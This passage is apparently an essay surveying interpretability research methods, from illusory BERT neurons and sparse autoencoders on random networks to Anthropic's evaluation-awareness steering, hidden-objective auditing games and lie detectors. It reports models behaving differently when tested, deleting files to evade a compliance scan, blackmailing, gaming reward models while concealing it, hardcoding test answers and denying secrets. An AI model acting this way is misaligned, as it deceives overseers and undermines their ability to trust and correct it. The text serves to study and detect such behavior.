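In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google Research (2021) found that a theme shared by the sentences that most activate a neuron can be badly misleading. They ran BERT, an early language model, on questions from the website Quora. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer all asked about the meaning of songs, so it would have been natural to call it a song-title neuron.

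Among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those about people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each theme was clear, but none carried over to the other collections.

The researchers then checked how common this was. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were the top examples or a random draw. Some sets came from individual neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons in the layer.

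| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A neuron's top examples | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction's top examples | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

An arbitrary direction therefore looked just as meaningful as a neuron. Across the study's four collections of text, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are likely to be similar. Different collections of text also occupy different regions, so the sentences farthest out change with the collection.

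Four years later, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) put sparse autoencoders to a harsher test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of about the same size, erasing what training had stored in them. In one version they kept the original embeddings, the table that gives each token its first list of numbers. In another they randomized the embeddings as well, and in a third they used the models as they were before training.

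They trained SAEs on all of these and on the normal models, using 100 million tokens of text. As a control, they also fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

For each autoencoder, the researchers picked 100 features at random and had another language model describe each one from its top examples. To test the descriptions, they showed the language model passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the description alone, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. Features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, while the control scored far worse. When the researchers repeated part of the study with ten times as much text, the results were similar.

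One feature from a fully randomized model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. It was automatically described as a feature for nouns that possess or have authority over something. Another feature responded to the letters "lat" in latimes, superlativeness and Dovlatov.

A random network can produce such features because it treats the same word in the same way each time. Suppose the activity $x$ combines a few features from a long list, so that $x = Dz$, where $D$ contains the directions of the features and $z$, which is mostly zeros, gives the strength of each one. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not which features are present, so an autoencoder may still find them. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication. In small experiments, random networks seemed to make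 even structureless inputs look somewhat like sparse combinations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

The researchers did find a difference that the average scores did not show. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained models also responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. The researchers conclude that autoencoders may well find learned concepts in trained models, but that a high average score is poor evidence that they have.

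Korznikov and colleagues later found a version of the problem that is harder to spot by reading the features. Their language models were trained normally, but parts of their autoencoders were random or nearly so. The best-scoring features still had themes abstract enough to impress a reader, such as future events and deadlines, or words for kindness and other good traits. These concepts may be real, since the language model was trained, but finding them did not show that the autoencoder had learned much.

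### What the signal can confirm

Under a strict reading of Olah and Jermyn's rule, none of these cases would have passed, because each pattern came from a network processing text, and the text is an obvious alternative source. But the rule requires researchers to exclude other sources and gives no method for doing so. One method is to replace what the network has learned with random directions or random weights and check whether the pattern survives. The same method exposed problems with saliency maps in 2018.

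BERT raises a further difficulty because the patterns people found there were real. They appeared in the top examples almost six times as often as in random sentences, and they reflected something true about how BERT groups sentences. A researcher would have been right to conclude that the network had some structure, but wrong to say that neuron 221 stood for song titles. The signal of structure can establish that something is there, but most practical uses of interpretability depend on knowing what it is. For example, someone who wants to suppress a model's awareness of being tested needs to know that the feature they suppress represents that awareness.

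Even so, the random-transformer study supports Olah and Jermyn's argument in one respect. The measure that failed was a summary score that many researchers trusted, and anyone who read the examples for the "Stark" feature would have seen the problem at once. The better measure also began with reading, since Heap and colleagues tried it because they and others had informally noticed that many features respond to just one token. Reading a few top examples isn't always enough, though. Heap and colleagues list a feature from a trained model that was supposedly about economic growth and business, yet the word "Development" activated it in all three of its top examples.

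### Whether the field has a paradigm

Olah and Jermyn's second premise depends on interpretability being a young field without settled concepts. Researchers often call such a field pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. In Kuhn's account, a new field starts without a paradigm and later settles on one. Researchers use it to solve puzzles until failures accumulate, and after a period of crisis a better paradigm replaces it.

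Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from neuroscience and connectionism, an older approach that studies thinking as the work of networks of simple units. In 1959, neuroscientists were already finding out which stimuli excite a neuron. They disabled parts of brains by heating or cooling them long before anyone ablated part of a language model. The main idea behind sparse autoencoders also comes from earlier work, research on vision in the 1990s.

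Sharkey sees two waves within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could contribute simply by showing that networks contained structure people could understand, but they had trouble explaining neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The second wave, from 2022, explained those neurons by superposition and used sparse autoencoders to separate the features. He thinks this wave is now in crisis too. It still has no satisfactory definition of a feature, and larger dictionaries keep splitting features into smaller ones. On top of these problems, the DeepMind team's disappointing results on harmful prompts finally set off the crisis.

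If Sharkey is right, the field has less need for the work Olah and Jermyn praise most. During the first wave, striking examples proved that there was something to find, but researchers could find another thousand readable features without learning what a feature is. Sharkey hopes for new theory and suggests breaking a network's weights into separate mechanisms, although he says this work is at an early stage.

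Sharkey does not push the historical claim very far. He calls the question subjective and accepts that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. When a commenter asked how the answer should change what researchers do, he replied that he wasn't sure it made much practical difference. Other commenters said that people who use the word usually mean that the field has no *good* paradigm. Olah and Jermyn need only this weaker claim, because metrics that rest on a poor concept of a feature are suspect even if the concept is sixty years old.

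Case studies also suffer without a good paradigm. Tan (2024), in *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, recalls Kuhn's view that research without a paradigm is little more than gathering facts, mostly at random. He also cites a well-known study in which researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple computer chip. Engineers understand such chips completely, so the researchers could check their findings against how the chip actually works. Disabling parts of the chip and recording its activity gave plausible-looking results that did not explain how it worked. Even many careful case studies can fail in this way.

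The record of the wider field of explainable AI gives little reason to think that having a paradigm protects a field much. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe two paradigms in explainable AI. Some researchers believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while others try to explain ordinary models after training. Madsen and colleagues find few successes in either paradigm, and say that both have repeatedly produced convincing explanations that later turned out not to match the model.

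Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every observation already contains some theory. This complicates the idea of looking first and theorizing later, though they do not tie the point to the field's age. A researcher who explores a model with a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that concepts are directions in the model's activity and that only a few are active at a time. Some popular designs add the assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important. The features the researcher then inspects are partly a product of those choices.

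Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that an explanation is good or bad relative to a purpose. Someone who wants a rough way to steer a model can accept less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about its behavior. This partly supports the critics, because a researcher with no purpose in mind cannot say how precise an explanation should be. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi count scientific curiosity as a purpose, so their argument does not require a practical task.

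### Predictions in place of benchmarks

Researchers who try to make AI more capable have long had public benchmarks on which they can quickly find out that an idea is bad, so they can work fast and argue about theory later. Interpretability has no agreed score for how well someone has understood a network. The lack of a score could be a reason to give researchers more freedom, but it is at least as good a reason to ask for stricter checks, because researchers can't rely on a benchmark to find their mistakes.

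One proposal is to build test networks whose workings researchers know in advance. But if developers train such a network realistically, they can't be sure it learned the intended method, and if they force it to use that method, it may no longer resemble the networks people want to understand.

The critics' answer avoids most of this difficulty. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows proxy tasks other than a "boring benchmark", such as finding a model organism's hidden goal or predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. A researcher can make this prediction after studying a single case closely, without a dataset or an agreed metric. The DeepMind team accepts this kind of test when the aim is understanding. The case study still comes first, as Olah and Jermyn want, and the researcher then commits to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

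Testing a simple prediction would have been enough to correct the interpretation of BERT. If neuron 221 represents song titles, sentences about songs should also activate it most in other collections of text. The prediction failed immediately when Bolukbasi and colleagues tried other collections.

The random transformers are a harder case for the critics. The automatic scores in that study already came from predictions that could have failed, since a language model had to use each description to judge where the feature was active. Yet the predictions passed even for features from networks that had learned nothing. A prediction is a useful test of what a network has learned only if it would probably fail for a network that had learned nothing, and researchers may have to try it on one to find out.

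Ayonrinde and Jaburi would ask for more, because falsifiability is only one of their four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. The explanation must also describe the model itself instead of the larger software system around it, refer to things that exist in the network, and trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match. Someone could predict which prompt will stop a behavior and still be wrong about why that prompt works. That may not matter much for the DeepMind team's purposes, as long as the prediction keeps working.

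This leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about method. Both sides allow open exploration, and both worry about metrics that look rigorous but measure the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn think that a sufficiently striking observation, like Hooke's of cells, counts as a result before anyone has derived a prediction from it. The DeepMind team would want the researcher to look for a test once the team's two-week limit on exploration is up.

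The tanh, BERT and random-transformer cases support early checks, since in each one a fairly simple comparison exposed an error that more of the same evidence would not have corrected. They are weaker evidence of how long it takes to find a concept worth testing. Hooke published his drawings in 1665, and biologists did not have a general theory of cells until the 1830s. A two-week limit would not have stopped him from making the drawings, but it is hard to see what test he could have proposed at the end of it.

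## Whether unplanned research pays off in ways plans cannot

Some defenders of open-ended research think that most great discoveries are as hard to foresee as cell theory was in Hooke's day, and that a field will therefore miss them if every project must have a plan.

### Galileo, Newton and Darwin

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers the DeepMind team with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which let people with poor sight go on working. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own with Murano glass, and improved the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed it to the Venetian senators, who could now spot ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, which had no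 such practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

Bau thinks AI puts researchers in a similar position. For the first time they have a second example of intelligence, and they can take this one apart. He wants them to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if there is no practical reason to find out.

A reader named Davi objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because Galileo had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added some context about Copernicus to the essay.

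The correction makes the story less useful against the DeepMind team. A scientist who already has a big question and points a new instrument where the answer might be is roughly following the team's advice to curious researchers to start with a topic that is likely to matter. The two sides still disagree about what matters, since Bau considers understanding the nature of thought a sufficient goal, while the DeepMind team wants advanced AI to go well. The team accepts that parts of its advice are less relevant to people whose goal is scientific understanding.

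The AI researcher Richard Ngo suspects that asking for a theory of change, an account of how a project will lead to some good outcome, steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

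Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental, engineering-type work, which for him includes much of what people usually call science. He argued that anyone who thinks such work can make AI substantially safer should lean toward it. He thought Ngo was assuming, without saying so, that it can't, and that many safety researchers would reject this assumption. Ngo answered that such work might reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that it can also do harm.

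Neither of them offered success rates. Newton and Darwin show that a breakthrough doesn't require a theory of change, but not that working without one makes a breakthrough more likely. Many of their contemporaries also followed their curiosity and are now forgotten. Shah's claim has a similar gap. Most progress may come from incremental work only because most work is incremental.

### Findings that led to better models

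Examples from AI are more relevant. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several discoveries about how networks work that later led to better networks. The discovery of induction heads influenced the design of two newer language-model architectures, BASED and H3. Image models improved when they were given register tokens, which are extra slots they can use for scratch work. Research on how models keep track of word order helped make today's very long inputs possible.

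Not all of these discoveries were unplanned. The work on word order began with a practical problem, a known limitation of the existing method. Induction heads, which came out of attempts to understand small language models, are a better example of an unplanned discovery.

A better architecture may not benefit someone concerned with safety, since it mainly makes AI more capable. Potts, writing in August 2025, admitted that he had no success story for safety. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required finding a circuit.

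The DeepMind team replies that the field already does too much open-ended work. That could be true even if open-ended projects are worth more on average than task-grounded ones, because the best puzzles probably attract people first and the next researcher must choose from the rest.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a field can pay for either 100 open-ended projects or 100 task-driven ones. Each open-ended project has a 2% chance of a major finding worth 40 units and otherwise yields nothing. Each task-driven project has a 50% chance of yielding 1 unit. These numbers are invented.

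The open-ended projects have an expected total of $100 \times 0.02 \times 40 = 80$ units, against 50 for the task-driven ones. But the open-ended projects also have a 13% chance of producing nothing, since $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, and a 27% chance of producing exactly one finding, worth 40 units. So about two times in five, the field would probably have got more from the task-driven projects, even though the open-ended ones had the higher expected total.

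The advantage also depends heavily on the chance of a major finding. If that chance were 1.25% rather than 2%, the expected totals would be equal. Telling the two rates apart with any confidence would take records of well over a thousand projects.

Suppose an open-ended project normally lasts 26 weeks, but the field stops each one after two weeks unless it shows early signs of a major finding. The same 2,600 weeks would then cover 1,300 starts instead of 100. Of these, 26 would lead to major findings if they ran to the end. Without the limit, the field could expect two such findings, so the limit leads to more if more than two of the 26 (about 8%) show early signs.

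This calculation leaves out the time spent following up. Suppose a fifth of the hopeless projects also look promising at two weeks and run for the remaining 24. The field can then start only about 380 projects, and the limit is better only if more than about 26% of the major findings show early signs. Both versions assume that researchers have hundreds of good ideas, which is optimistic.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of open-ended projects lead to something major, how valuable those findings are relative to a solved task, or what proportion looked promising after two weeks. The DeepMind team's view that researchers persist too long with bad ideas comes from experience, as does its critics' faith in curiosity.

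### How Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5

Without success rates, the best available evidence comes from tracing individual projects. Both sides most readily cite a case in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model's safety tests.

One of these tests used honeypots, invented situations in which the model could misbehave to its own advantage and apparently get away with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on any of 100 honeypot prompts, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

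To find out whether this awareness caused the good behavior, the researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, including four that had become more active on such tests as training went on, one of them labeled "fake or suspicious content". The other four vectors came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the model's activity at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from its activity at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". If the result is $v$ and the model's ordinary activity is $h$, steering replaces $h$ with $h - \alpha v$ at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

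Steering away from any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Steering away from some of them also made it misbehave, mostly in 1% to 5% of cases, with a maximum of 8% to 9%. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random SAE features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself to cause the misbehavior.

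In one scenario, the model has been sharing its company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to reveal this. It can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from a vector for being tested, it deleted the files without discussing whether it should. This suggests that unspoken awareness of the test had contributed to the refusal, but Anthropic allows that the steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

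The effect of steering varied a good deal between tests. Steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to between one and a few on 50 prompts that invited the model to sabotage research, while Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved on over 40% of them. The rate stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. The 8% figure therefore comes from the most effective steering on one test, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the model's true rate of misbehavior.

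#### A simple method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* emphasizes that a vector from a single pair of prompts was the best method in this case, despite the effort the field had put into SAEs. Nanda (2025) goes further in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that the field's ambitious reverse engineering had been basically useless here.

The comparison was looser than that verdict suggests. The researchers gave all the SAE features the same strength, left the prompt-pair vectors at different lengths, and adjusted the overall strengths by trial and error. In a separate set of 50 automated audits, the "fake or suspicious content" feature was one of at least two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behavior. SAEs also helped show that the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness had grown during training. Still, the simple vectors steered the model at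 least as well as the features did, which is awkward for people who had hoped SAEs would provide much cleaner concepts.

#### How unplanned it was

The casual question that started the project had no quick answer. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone, so the team had to keep exploring to understand why.

If the researchers had set a fixed target, such as finding the vector that produced the most misbehavior, they might have found one that simply makes a model behave badly. They needed to aim at suppressing the awareness, without optimizing for the rate of misbehavior. This is probably the case's strongest support for Lindsey's wariness of objective tasks during research.

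But the question came up during a safety audit of a model that Anthropic was preparing to release, and the audit had an obvious problem to solve. Like Galileo, the researchers had a reason to look where they did. The DeepMind team therefore has some justification for using the same project as its leading example of a proxy task.

#### What else the vector may have changed

The most serious doubt is still that the vectors may have carried more than evaluation awareness and so caused the misbehavior directly. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't appear to represent ethics, but could not rule it out.

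The later paper *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering an OpenAI model with sycophancy-related features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming-related features. So a vector named after one of these concepts may well affect another.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a clearer failure in models that judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Nearly all their errors were answers of "entailment" when the right answer was "contradiction". A vector made by comparing successes with failures therefore tends to capture a preference for one answer rather than any skill at reasoning. Anthropic's prompt pairs avoid that particular mistake because the researchers did not choose them based on the model's behavior.

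The effect is also not universal. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness in two other models did not increase their measured self-preservation.

Steering may not be the best tool for the job, although the DeepMind team wrote in 2025 that it could not think of another method it expected to do better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model whose output contains a particular marker more often when there are signs that it is being evaluated. Stating in the prompt that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, and prompts generally worked better than steering vectors. Prompts may work less well against evaluation awareness in a capable model, but the result is a reason to include prompting in future comparisons.

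The method began with a question that sounded idle, and despite remaining doubts, it became a routine part of Anthropic's audits. The company used it again in 2026 on an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, this time with three vectors made from automatically generated pairs of prompts. Steering with these vectors modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

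### The Assistant and its emotions

Lindsey's team also supervised a project that began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The Assistant is the helpful character that a chatbot normally plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 275 characters, including editors, jesters and oracles. They recorded each model's internal activity as it answered the same 240 questions in character, then looked for the direction along which that activity differed most between characters.

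In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. Each model's normal personality was almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activity of the normal Assistant minus the average for the other characters. Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on another identity, and stronger steering often gave it a mystical, theatrical way of speaking.

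Models also drifted along the axis without steering, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. In one conversation, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers responded with activation capping, which intervenes only when the model's activity along the axis goes outside the normal range, and then holds it at the edge of that range. This reduced harmful and bizarre responses without making the models less capable.

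This project is the hardest to reconcile with the two-week limit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, and only later chose tasks such as resisting jailbreaks. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had tried to set tasks from the start. Even with an extension, the team's two-week limit could easily have ended the work too soon. But much of the evidence that the axis was useful came from the tasks, and nobody knows how quickly a team that set out to prevent jailbreaks would have found it.

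The DeepMind team had the opposite experience with a large set of Gemini 3 Pro training transcripts. It reports that the work was much less productive until it had a goal, such as finding strange behavior. The team then found some evaluation awareness and apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The model's safety report briefly covers the investigation.

#### From stories to a system card

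In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) wanted to know why language models sometimes seem to have emotional reactions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

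To test whether these vectors affected the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then rated each activity with the Elo system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the emotion's natural activity had predicted the model's preferences.

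The vectors also affected how often the model blackmailed people, flattered them or exploited flaws in how its work was scored. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they do not imply the model feels anything. The researchers were interested in safety from the start, but their central question was about an odd behavior that nobody had asked them to fix.

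Anthropic published the study on 2 April 2026. Five days later, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview used emotion vectors to help explain why a feature for risky code sometimes led the model to refuse a task. The emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all for negative, intense emotions, though the similarity was slight.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the card, reports that steering the model toward peaceful or relaxed emotions reduced its deliberation and made it more destructive, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Someone planning a safety measure from human intuition might well have tried to make the model calmer.

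The vectors were useful in the audit, but only to a fairly limited extent, since they helped explain the model's behavior, which is a lower standard than changing a decision about the model. In the same audit, Anthropic had trouble tracing how training had changed the model's misbehavior to particular internal representations. In some cases, the simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases worked better.

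The five-day gap also means that the emotion study was not pure science that someone found a use for years later. The same company was probably working on both at once, so a promising idea could easily pass from one to the other. That may be a good way to organize research, but it is quite different from Newton's situation.

### Missing failures and early access

These projects are well known because they worked. Anthropic's interpretability team lists around forty publications from December 2021 to November 2025, but not the projects it abandoned. Its regular updates report some failures, such as the tanh penalty, and minor findings that Anthropic says it is unlikely to turn into papers. Even with these included, nobody outside the company can say how many open-ended questions produced nothing for each one that produced a steering method or the Assistant Axis.

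Task-driven research has the same problem. The DeepMind team says it bases its advice on lessons from many projects, but it describes only a handful, most of which succeeded. A lab could learn a lot by recording why each project started and how promising it looked after two weeks, before anyone knew how it would end.

Lindsey's team also benefited from early access to new frontier models and from private training data. The first researcher to look inside such a model has a good chance of finding something interesting, with or without a plan. The Sonnet 4.5 project used internal snapshots from different stages of training, which outsiders could not have obtained. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, where the team had to train its own models to behave differently under evaluation.

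The Assistant Axis is an exception, because Lu and colleagues used models that anyone can download, though they had guidance from Anthropic researchers. Their project is better evidence than the Sonnet 4.5 case that open-ended research can pay off outside a frontier lab. It took at least twice as long as the DeepMind team would normally allow before checking for results.

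## Whether task tests reward shallow methods

The Assistant Axis project began with a month or two of exploration, then used tasks to show that the axis was useful. Some defenders of open-ended research distrust this use of tasks. They think a method can do well on a task while revealing nothing about how the model works, and that the field will suffer if tests keep rewarding such methods.

Defenders of curiosity-driven science argue that a proxy task is never quite the same as the goal behind it. A shallow method can therefore score well without meeting the goal, for example by detecting a habit of wording that happens to accompany lying in the test cases. People who choose projects by score will then keep the shallow method and abandon slower work that was producing real understanding.

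Hardly anyone disputes that proxies are imperfect. Researchers can check whether a shallow method is exploiting a particular task, but it is much harder to check whether the focus on scores displaces better research, because they would need to know what work people would otherwise have done.

### A lie detector that learns a phrase

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a benchmark contains lies and honest answers, and that the model writes "to be completely honest" in 90% of the lies. One detector looks for that phrase, and catches 98% of the lies that contain it and 5% of those that don't. A second detector responds to whatever happens inside the model when it states something it believes is false, and catches 80% of all lies. Both detectors wrongly flag 1% of honest answers.

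If a share $p$ of the lies contain the phrase, the first detector catches $0.98p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.93p$ of them. On the benchmark, where $p = 0.9$, it catches 89% and the second detector catches 80%. If only a tenth of the lies in real use contain the phrase, the first catches 14% and the second still catches 80%. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.81, so the detector that scores higher on the benchmark is better in real use only if more than about 81% of the lies there contain the phrase.

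The example also assumes what defenders need to prove, namely that the second detector keeps its 80% when the setting changes.

Something similar may have happened in *Rift* (2026), which trained a linear probe to tell a small model's lies from its honest answers. Every prompt for a lie began by proposing a fiction game, while the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template. It trained the probe on one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as history. But the template stayed the same, so a probe that had learned only the template would have passed this test.

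### Separate scores for understanding and intervention

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, applies the argument to the DeepMind team's program. It proposes scoring interpretability research separately on understanding and intervention. The understanding score measures whether researchers learned something real about how a model represents, computes or generalizes. The intervention score measures whether a method improved a chosen result, such as how often a model deceives people. A method can do well on either score and badly on the other.

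The essay warns that researchers who try to measure both how well they understand a model and how much they improve its results will end up measuring only the improvement, because it is easier to see. Work on a model's internals also takes more resources than prompting, yet has to outperform prompting to continue. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving its results.

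This is a plausible account of incentives, but the essay names no promising line of research that was abandoned because it performed worse than a baseline. Its main example is natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method for describing a model's internal activity in English, which the essay suggests may fail on both scores. The method has attracted plenty of further work, so it shows at most that a method can attract research without explaining much. It is also unclear why researchers must choose between the two scores, since they could report them separately.

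The DeepMind team insists on beating baselines mainly when a project offers a new method instead of an insight. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also expects most contributions to safety to be about methods, because facts about today's models seldom apply directly to future ones. Most projects would then still have to beat a baseline, which gives the worry raised in the essay some force.

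The team's main answer is that it shares this fear. It cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it, and even says it would be reasonable not to study lie detection until someone finds better natural examples of deception.

Tasks can also test understanding directly, as when researchers try to extract harmful knowledge from a model that has learned to refuse requests for it. The team counts a simple method as a success if it works, and no longer thinks that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behavior. A correct explanation of a model's behavior still counts if it came from reading the model's written reasoning. This is a good answer to the worry about shallow methods when researchers can check the explanation, but less reassuring when they know only that a method scored well.

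### The hidden-objective game

The team's leading example of a task about understanding is an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret objective and asked teams of researchers to find it.

The objective was to exploit errors in the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first read documents about an invented paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, but others could do real damage, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model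 to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

To win, investigators had to find the motive that connected the odd behaviors, not just a taste for chocolate. This makes the game a much better test of understanding than a benchmark with a label for each answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. But anyone who thought to search the training data for reward models could find documents that explained the whole scheme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this game relied crucially on access to that data.

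Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have worked in much the same way. In a later automated version of the game, AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, which included the revealing documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was essentially a complicated way to search for incriminating text. Even a task about understanding can therefore have a shortcut, although researchers can block this one by withholding the data.

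### Auditing 56 models

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They chose 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behavior either through example conversations or through documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

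The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each investigation with ten guesses, one of which had to be right. These are some of the success rates:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
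| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat.

The white-box tools, which use the model's internals, included SAEs and steering vectors. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the tougher training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the model had learned its behavior.

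The winning tool probably benefited from the way the researchers had built the models. Having the models continue plain text revealed the behavior more than 80% of the time when they had learned it from documents, presumably because they tended to write similar documents. It helped much less when the models had learned the behavior from conversations. This supports the defenders' claim that a task can reward a method for exploiting a quirk of the test.

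The results for the hardest models are more awkward for defenders. These models had learned from conversations and then gone through the tougher training against confession, which mostly removed the shortcut. No tool, black-box or white-box, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

The SAEs' poor results are partly the investigator agent's fault. One model secretly wrote code that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE surfaced features for the format of programming-competition problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behavior. A better investigator might have used the clue. On another model, which was secretly hostile to AI regulation, SAEs raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, while two of the black-box tools raised them to 15.

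### Lie detectors in new settings

If probes rely on superficial cues, they should fail when the kind of lie changes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute by comparing lies that a model was prompted to tell with lies that came from its training.

For the trained lies, they built 13 model organisms that reasoned openly about a secret but denied it in their answers. One model's secret was that its user was a woman. It used the feminine "allée" when translating a sentence into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

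Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
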